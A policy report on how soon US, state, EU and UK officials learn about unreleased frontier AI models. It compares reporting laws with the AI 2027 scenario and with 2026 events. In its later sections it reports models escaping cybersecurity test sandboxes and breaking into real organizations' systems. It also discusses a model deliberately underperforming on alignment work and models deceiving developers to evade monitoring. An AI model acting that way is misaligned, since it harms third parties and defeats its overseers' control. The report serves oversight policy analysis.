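The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities." The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as covered frontier models. Agencies may share the results with developers, but the public can't see where the threshold lies. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that tripled the pace of AI research but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Such a model would be unusual, since AI research and hacking both depend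 on programming skill. Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is good at both.

The framework allows a developer to ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the threshold. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," and can help the government choose those partners.

The words "under development" let officials learn about a model before it is finished, but only if the developer approaches them. The order sets no date for doing so and doesn't specify whether a finished model that staff use every day still counts as under development.

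The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, who might be companies that run critical infrastructure, and the public may have to wait much longer. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first, so under the order the government would have gotten the model before they did. The period is at most 30 days, and a lab counts it back from the planned release date. If the lab plans no release, as with Anthropic's Model 2, there is no date to count from.

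The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Read literally, this rules out requiring permission but leaves open whether the government could require a report. The order itself creates no duty to report and no penalty for labs that decline to take part. The government's separate use of export controls in 2026 led to a debate about whether licensing existed in practice.

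The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers don't take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. A lab that wants to hide something about its models therefore has a reason not to join.

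The same analysis describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after public release. Those agreements left out some frontier companies, and they too focus on public release.

### The duty Trump revoked in 2025

For almost 15 months the United States had a stronger rule, at least on paper. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies that were developing the largest models or intended to. The reports had to cover their training plans, who held the model weights, how the companies protected those weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. The main threshold was 10^26 operations, or basic calculations, during training.

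Training triggered the reporting requirement, whether or not the company ever released the model. A lab would have had to report Agent-2 before finishing it. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it hadn't completed the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The revocation left in place the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from companies, with subpoenas if necessary. A new order could therefore restore the duty, as long as Congress keeps renewing that power. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, and agencies can write reporting terms into contracts, as the Defense Department could with OpenBrain. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, which might give officials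 more contact with new models as customers.

To use any of these powers well, officials need to know what to ask for. For example, they can write a subpoena about a secret model much more easily once someone has revealed that the model exists.

### California's two kinds of report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that train such models and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

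Labs must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Deploying a model here means making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation, so a model used only internally never triggers this report. The British agreement in *AI 2027* has the same gap. California law partly fills the gap with a separate duty.

Under that duty, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about in writing. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

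- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 doesn't specify what an assessment must cover. But a lab must write and publish its own safety framework that describes how it assesses risks from internal use, and the state can seek a penalty if the lab doesn't follow that framework.

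According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The other kind of report covers critical safety incidents, including those during internal use, and smaller frontier developers must file it too. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

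Most of the listed incidents count only if someone has already been harmed. Theft of a model's weights, for example, must result in death or injury, so China's theft of Agent-2 wouldn't qualify by itself. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

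Agent-4's deliberately poor work on alignment tasks might meet that definition. If OpenBrain had reported it within 15 days, California would probably have known before the *New York Times* did. But the company's leaders considered the evidence circumstantial and could have argued that they hadn't discovered an incident yet.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in published documents or elsewhere, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenBrain's assurance to the President might break the California law even if it was sincere, because it may not have been reasonable after an inconclusive check of Agent-3.

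The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue to collect it. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this category. Developers below the revenue threshold also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. A lab that sold nothing and ran on investors' money would fall below the threshold, so it could use a very powerful model without owing the state any summaries.

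The computing threshold may be the bigger problem. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A reply points out that the strongest models could still have used more. If so, SB 53 still covers the models that matter most for takeoff, but it will miss increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027, to recommend whether to update the definition.

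### New York and Illinois in 2027

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions, including the narrow treatment of stolen weights. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York gives labs less time and less discretion. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. This standard would make it harder for OpenBrain's executives to wait for proof. Labs also need the office's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

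The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State. This limit hardly matters for a product sold nationwide, but it could exclude an internal model that runs in Texas and is used only by staff in California. Large developers working in the state must also file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models.

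Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same 72-hour limit and maximum penalties as New York's law. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

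Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that whistleblower protection starts in January 2027, while the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start in January 2028. The clause on internal-use summaries has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply from January 2027 with the rest of the law.

The Illinois audits will be the first check in these three states that doesn't rely entirely on what the lab says about itself. Each year a large developer must hire an independent auditor and give the auditor unredacted versions of its published safety documents, along with any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send that copy to the state.

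However, the auditor judges whether the lab followed the law, including its own framework, and doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. Annual audits are also slow compared with a takeoff. OpenBrain's committee votes on Agent-4 in autumn 2027, before the first Illinois audit would have begun.

### Would Washington see a state report?

Federal security officials might see a state report, but none of the three laws requires the state to pass it on.

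California may send incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and national security. The law doesn't list summaries of risk from internal use among the documents the state may forward, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois also authorizes its officials to forward incident reports, but that authorization doesn't mention the summaries.

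New York allows more sharing. Its office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. From 2027, the clearest legal way for a routine report on an internal model to reach the NSA or the White House would therefore be through New York's financial regulator.

The federal government could also keep a report from reaching California, because SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If OpenBrain's Defense Department contract forbade the company to discuss Agent-2 with anyone else, the company might be able to legally withhold its summary.

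### Employees as a legal channel

In *AI 2027*, the public learns about Agent-4 because somebody breaks the rules. California law now prohibits labs from preventing certain employees from telling the state attorney general or "a federal authority" about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or retaliating against them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger, but not proof.

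This is the most direct legal route from a lab's safety team to federal officials, because the employee doesn't have to wait for a quarterly summary or for the state to forward anything. The researchers who wrote the memo about Agent-4 would probably qualify. If OpenBrain then fired one of them and the researcher showed that the report had contributed to the firing, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the researcher anyway.

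The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier version also covered contractors, but the legislature removed them. The new section doesn't list newspapers among the recipients of protected disclosures, so it wouldn't cover the leak to the *New York Times*. Conflicting federal law and contracts also override it, which matters at a company like OpenBrain, where staff hold security clearances.

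Illinois offers similar protection from January 2027. New York's final law left it out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The RAISE Act itself would therefore not protect an employee who thought a lab's report to New York was misleading.

### The European Union and Britain

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk," a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American states' threshold, so it would cover many of the models that SB 53 misses. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that disclosures under the Act go directly to regulators, whereas California's model reports appear on a company's website.

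A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Notice can therefore come before training ends. The provider must also assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. An explanatory passage at the start of the Act adds that they shouldn't apply to a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that AI research is essential to a lab's next product, but a lab that never offered Agent-2 in Europe would still have a good case for disclosing nothing about it.

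Companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They must also report the theft of a model's weights, which the code classifies as a serious incident, within five days. The American state laws require a report of such a theft only if someone is hurt.

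Britain set up UK AISI without any legal power to demand access to a model. It gets access through agreements with the labs, so whether it sees an internal model depends on how each agreement is worded and how the lab chooses to interpret it.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Does internal use count? | Who receives it | How soon | If the lab doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The lab's own choice | Only if the lab volunteers the model | Federal agencies, including the NSA | No deadline | No penalty |
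| SB 53, summaries | An assessment of risk from internal use | Yes | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the lab's schedule | Up to $1 million |
| SB 53, incidents | A critical safety incident | Yes | The same office | 15 days | Up to $1 million, for large developers |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Both of the above | Yes, if the model is partly in New York | Department of Financial Services | Three months for summaries, 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
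| SB 315, from 2027 | Both of the above, plus audits from 2028 | Yes | Illinois emergency agency, and the attorney general for incidents | Three months for summaries, 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
| EU AI Act | Reaching the threshold, or a serious incident | Probably not | European Commission | Two weeks for notification | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million |
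| UK AISI agreements | Whatever the agreement covers | Depends on the wording | UK AISI | As agreed | No legal penalty |

### One internal model, date by date

Suppose a lab in San Francisco, with offices in New York and Chicago, starts using a model like Agent-2 on Monday, December 7, 2026. The lab's revenue is well above $500 million, and training the model took more than 10^26 operations. Staff in all three offices use the model for AI research, and the lab doesn't plan to release it. On December 14 the safety team finishes an assessment and concludes that an escaped copy might be able to hack into other servers and avoid detection, though the team can't tell whether the model would try. The lab sends California a summary every three months and last did so on October 15.

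| Date | What the lab owes |
|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | Nothing, because no rule requires notice that staff have started using a model |
| December 14, 2026 | Nothing yet, though the lab may ask the federal government to test the model |
| January 15, 2027 | A summary of the assessment, to California |
| April 1, 2027 | First summaries to New York and Illinois, if their three-month periods start on January 1 |
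| No date | Any report to the federal government, the European Commission or UK AISI |

California learns of the risk 39 days after staff start using the model, and the other two states after 115 days. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, so the lab would have made about four months of progress at the old rate by day 39 and more than eleven months by day 115. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council within about a month, a little sooner than California's law would have required.

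Some incidents would require an earlier report. If staff discovered on December 21 that the model had been lying to them to get around monitoring, and this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the lab would have to report it to California by January 5. The New York and Illinois laws wouldn't yet be in force on December 21. If staff found the same behavior on January 4, the lab would have to report it to those two states by January 7 and to California by January 19. If spies stole the weights and nobody was hurt, the lab wouldn't have to report the theft to any of the three states.

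Even if the lab filed everything on time, officials could miss a lot. No rule requires the lab to list its internal models. A summary has to cover the catastrophic risks the lab assessed, but not everything the model can do. It could also leave out that some of the safety team disagreed with the conclusion, as long as the summary wasn't misleading.

The largest omission in the state laws is the speed-up in AI research. They don't list it as a catastrophic risk, so a lab could triple its pace of progress without having to report it. What outsiders know about this comes mostly from voluntary disclosure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the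 frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published another measure, how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training, and remarked that labs rarely share such data. A lab could legally withhold any of these figures.

### Proposals before Congress

Several federal proposals would change this, but none had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to follow transparency rules, report incidents and undergo outside audits. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

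The Congressional Research Service also lists a House bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. Such a rule would not cover Agent-2 if "deployment" meant release to customers.

Some proposals would also remove existing duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws. If Congress cancelled the state reports on internal use without creating a federal equivalent, officials could have less information than they do now.

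In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Of these, the embedded evaluators would matter most for unreleased models. Amodei's earlier plan would give them access similar to an employee's, so they could learn about a model like Agent-2 when staff start using it. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

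Amodei calls the proposal an early outline, and it isn't a bill. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by November 30. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and may try to pass a law, though the White House might resist.

Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the wait in the example began on December 7, the lab couldn't use its model for that work until February 5 at the earliest, three weeks after California's summary was due.

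## What did governments learn about unreleased models in 2026, and how soon?

During 2026, US officials heard about several powerful models before the public could use them. The information usually came from the company that built the model and was usually about hacking. Officials learned less reliably about models misbehaving during testing, partly because the labs themselves took weeks or months to notice the misbehavior.

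These episodes can test only the early stages of the scenarios. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, a pace between those of the fictional Agent-1 and Agent-2 stages.

### How soon officials heard about Mythos

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24. The public learned of the model by accident 30 days later, on March 26, when Fortune (2026) reported that descriptions of it, including a draft blog post, had been in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that early-access customers were already trying the model. The system card came out 42 days after internal use began.

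Three days after the leak, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Those officials therefore had an awareness delay of at most 33 days. The report doesn't say when the warnings began, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew about the model before the public did, or whether some customers had it before anyone in government knew of it.

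Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in April that the company had briefed the Trump administration about its Mythos model, saying "the government has to know about this stuff" (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026). Anthropic had sued the Defense Department a month earlier, as Çelebi (2026) notes, and officials were trying to blacklist the company as a supply chain risk. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain briefs a White House that is inclined to help it, but a lab evidently doesn't need friendly relations with a government to tell it about a dangerous capability.

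It is unknown what the Pentagon knew about Mythos as that dispute developed. In a forum comment (*joanv's shortform*), joanv asks whether the military's demands were a response to the model, but offers no evidence that they were.

The White House reacted quickly once it knew about Mythos. QOSHE's *Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) describes several agencies responding within days to find out how powerful AI was becoming. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that by April 16 the White House was negotiating to use Mythos inside the federal government despite the blacklisting effort. The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks might cover advance access for agencies, according to AI Magazine's *Inside Anthropic CEO's Mythos Talk with the White House*.

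### Who else heard in April

On April 21, two weeks after Anthropic publicly announced Mythos, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the country's main civilian cyber defense agency, still didn't have the model, although some other agencies were using it. CISA helps banks and power plants protect themselves, and those industries were worried about the attacks that Mythos might make easier. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, CISA has ten of the silo's 50 government places.

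Intelligence agencies learned more. By late June they had worked with Anthropic on a test in which Mythos found flaws in classified government systems within hours, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026). The date of the test is unknown. Officials who took part no longer had to rely on Anthropic's description of the model's hacking skill.

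Congress was also briefed sooner than it is in *AI 2027*. On April 23, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos 58 days earlier. The briefings covered recent models and what they meant for critical infrastructure. OpenAI, which was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers, said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week as well as the White House. Both companies were also arranging access for federal agencies.

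Axios calls the House session one of the first between lawmakers and the companies about these cyber threats, while Anthropic describes it as part of a regular series for congressional staff. The audience was mostly staff, and members of the committee were still catching up with products already on the market. At another briefing that month, members saw how people could misuse AI models after getting around the safeguards. Representative Andy Ogles said afterward that Congress was "light years behind" and that much of what he had seen was available off the shelf.

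State officials appear to have known less. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries required under SB 53, issued a bulletin titled *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) on April 28. It describes the risk partly by citing a security company's account of what Anthropic had said. This is weak evidence about what the office knew, since the office couldn't have published a confidential summary. But a local government would have learned little from the bulletin that it couldn't have read in the press.

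### What prompted the export order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its newer Mythos 5 model. The company had told the government the planned date several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Two days later, on Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials. It had a report showing that its staff had gotten past the safeguards and accessed capabilities that threatened national security. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. By Friday night Anthropic had taken both models offline.

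The Commerce Department forced the shutdown with a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, used Mythos or Fable. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick expressed concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The government didn't publish the letter, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relies largely on Anthropic's description of it.

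The government knew well in advance that Fable was coming, but the finding that changed its mind came from other companies after the release. Its response was the fastest of the year, taking about 24 hours from Amazon's call to the shutdown. In the scenarios, officials hear from the lab, a whistleblower or government testers, but never from a business that has tried the product and found a flaw in it.

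Much of the technical discussion came afterward. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported on June 15 that three of Anthropic's senior technical staff were about to meet the Commerce Department, and that further meetings were planned at the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Sources blamed the hasty use of such a blunt measure on personality clashes and a government struggling to keep up.

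On June 26 the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. It ended the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

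While the order against Anthropic was still in force, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI had already shown officials its plans and what the unreleased model could do. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government had never before asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

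OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the request on June 24, according to The Information. Two days later, about 20 companies got access. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI met with officials, and that the administration cleared a general launch on July 7, which followed on July 9. Officials therefore knew about the model at least 15 days before the public could use it. It is unknown when OpenAI's own staff started using the model, so it is also unknown how much later officials learned about it.

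It is unclear whether this amounted to licensing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its own case as voluntary and said only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Altman was blunter in a memo to staff, writing that the government was approving access customer by customer, as Quartz (2026) reports.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. There is a good case for this. Anthropic needed a license before foreigners could use its models. OpenAI didn't, but it received its request less than two weeks after officials forced its main competitor's best models offline, and few companies would have felt free to refuse. Both companies then waited for permission to sell more widely.

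The administration's formal answer is the June executive order, which calls its framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials also presented the action against Anthropic as a response to a particular danger. They told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The order against Anthropic was temporary and applied only to that company. But a normal licensing system has published criteria and deadlines, and this one had neither. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The critics' description fits the events of June and July better than the administration's, though two cases are little evidence of a system.

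The order's legal basis is also unsettled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that export law normally governs transfers of sensitive technology, but Lutnick applied it to the use of a model.

This arrangement helps officials learn about unreleased models, because a lab that expects to need approval will show them its next product early. The lab has much less reason to show them a model it never intends to sell. The June order's license requirement did cover foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, but it restricted who could use the models and didn't require the company to report anything about them.

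### The break-ins that labs were slow to notice

In the summer of 2026, several labs disclosed that models had gotten onto the open internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into real organizations' systems. The largest case involved a model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. OpenAI never meant to release it, so a review of new products would have missed it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorized internet access to May 26. One team at OpenAI saw signs of it in late May, but the leaders handling a related security incident on July 5 didn't understand what it was. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing. Around July 10, the models began to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected its own models to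 the break-in.

It therefore took OpenAI about ten days to discover that its models were attacking another company, and eight weeks from the first unauthorized access to understand the problem. It might have taken less time if OpenAI had used AI to monitor the models' written reasoning during these tests, as it already did for many of its models. OpenAI calculates that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

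Law enforcement first heard from the victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, mentions a report to law enforcement agencies. OpenAI hadn't yet worked out that its own models were responsible, so it couldn't have told anyone. It announced its involvement on July 21. Two days later, a White House official said that Kratsios had been briefed, but didn't say when or by whom (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*).

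OpenAI's other contacts with the government are unclear. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But Casar (2026) complained in September that OpenAI named no agency in its written reply to his questions. The two accounts are compatible, but neither gives a date for any contact.

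CAISI had been testing GPT-5.6 only days before the break-in. Copies of GPT-5.6 took part, but Internal Model 1, which OpenAI at first described as more capable than GPT-5.6, did most of the damage. It is unknown whether CAISI had heard of Internal Model 1. The public learned of the model on July 21, but OpenAI (2026) did not explain until July 28 that it was a research prototype that would never go on sale.

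OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, starting on July 23. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations, the earliest about three months before, in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company contacted the victims on July 27 and went public on July 30. Neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed anything. The post doesn't mention telling any government.

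That search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a fourth break-in, which Anthropic's model had carried out in January. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while gathering records for METR. It disclosed the break-in on September 9, after widening the search to 481 million records.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, and that they had dismissed good evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly kept going. It was most worried about Mythos 5. Anthropic had published the first post in good faith, but officials who relied on it had a milder account of the problem for 41 days.

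The break-in involving Mythos 5 had probably already happened when officials and executives were negotiating in June over whether the model was safe to share, since Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model. Nobody in the negotiations knew about it. Anthropic couldn't have told officials, however honest it was, because it didn't look for such cases until late July.

Meta's case is the least documented. On August 5 it confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company during testing, and said it had learned this from Irregular, its outside testing firm. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) gives no date for the break-in. Two days after Meta's confirmation, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to its chief executive to ask whether the company had told any federal agency, which one, and when, because she had no official record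 to consult.

On August 4, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because the government agency ran the tests itself, it didn't depend on the lab to find or report the problem.

AEI points out that the OpenAI case wouldn't have triggered a report under the state laws in California, New York or Illinois. According to KQED, California's law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

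Congress had to ask OpenAI for information. On August 3, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee announced that they had requested a briefing from the company, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). By September 10, a Senate subcommittee had opened an investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

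### The December warning about encryption

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

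They didn't say when they told the government. On December 2 the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. If that was a reaction to the discoveries, officials knew about them at least three days before the public did.

According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the US government briefed the British cybersecurity agency in December, and the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency learned enough to judge the finding for itself. In *AI 2027*, Washington also decides what London learns about the best American models, but it hands over obsolete ones.

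### The dates side by side

For models and discoveries, the main question is when officials heard relative to everyone else.

| Episode | First internal use or discovery | Officials told | Public learned | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | February 24 | By March 29 | March 26, through a leak | Company briefing |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Unknown | By the week of April 20 | By April 28 | Company briefing |
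| Fable 5, planned release | Unknown | Before June 9 | By June 9 | Company notice |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, weak safeguards | Unknown | June 11 | By June 13 | Calls from Amazon and others |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | By June 24 | By June 25 | Company preview, then CAISI tests |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Unknown | Before December 5 | December 5 | Company report |

The break-ins need another column, because the labs didn't know about them when they happened.

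| Break-in | When it happened | When the lab noticed | Officials told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | Unknown | September 9 |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April or later | July 24 | Unknown | July 30 |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From about July 10 | July 19–20 | By July 16 from the victim, and by July 23 about OpenAI's role | July 16, and July 21 about OpenAI's role |
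| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 5 |
| Mythos 5 in UK AISI's test | Unknown | Unknown | UK AISI ran the test | August 4 |

Mythos Preview is the only model with a published date for first internal use, so outsiders can't work out a limit on how long officials took to learn about any of the others.

### How the year compares with the scenarios

The early part of *AI 2027* looks fairly accurate on this subject. Officials heard about Mythos within about a month, mainly because of its hacking skill, as they do with Agent-2 in the scenario. Mythos could find unknown software flaws by the spring, a few months before FrontierAI's model does in "Arms Race."

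Reporting on how much AI was speeding up the labs' own research is much harder to find. Press accounts of the briefings mention cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and Chinese copying of American models, but not this speed-up. Officials could have read about it in the Mythos Preview system card, where Anthropic wrote that the model had improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic concluded that AI-driven research wasn't the cause, and that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, but it held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. This may be the document's most important warning for anyone worried about takeoff, and an official who followed only the news about hacking would have missed it.

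This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the briefings were classified, reporters find hacking easier to write about than research productivity, and the White House's April review of how powerful AI was becoming may well have covered the subject. A few officials may have known a great deal about it and kept quiet.

In other respects, 2026 differed from the scenarios. Congressional staff heard early, and UK AISI tested Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards, though it is unclear whether it did so before the model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic also published long, unflattering accounts of how their models had misbehaved. No lab in the scenarios does this after a comparable failure.

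However, OpenAI spoke up only after its victim had announced the break-in, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had spoken up. It is hard to know what either company would have done with the same finding if nobody else had noticed.

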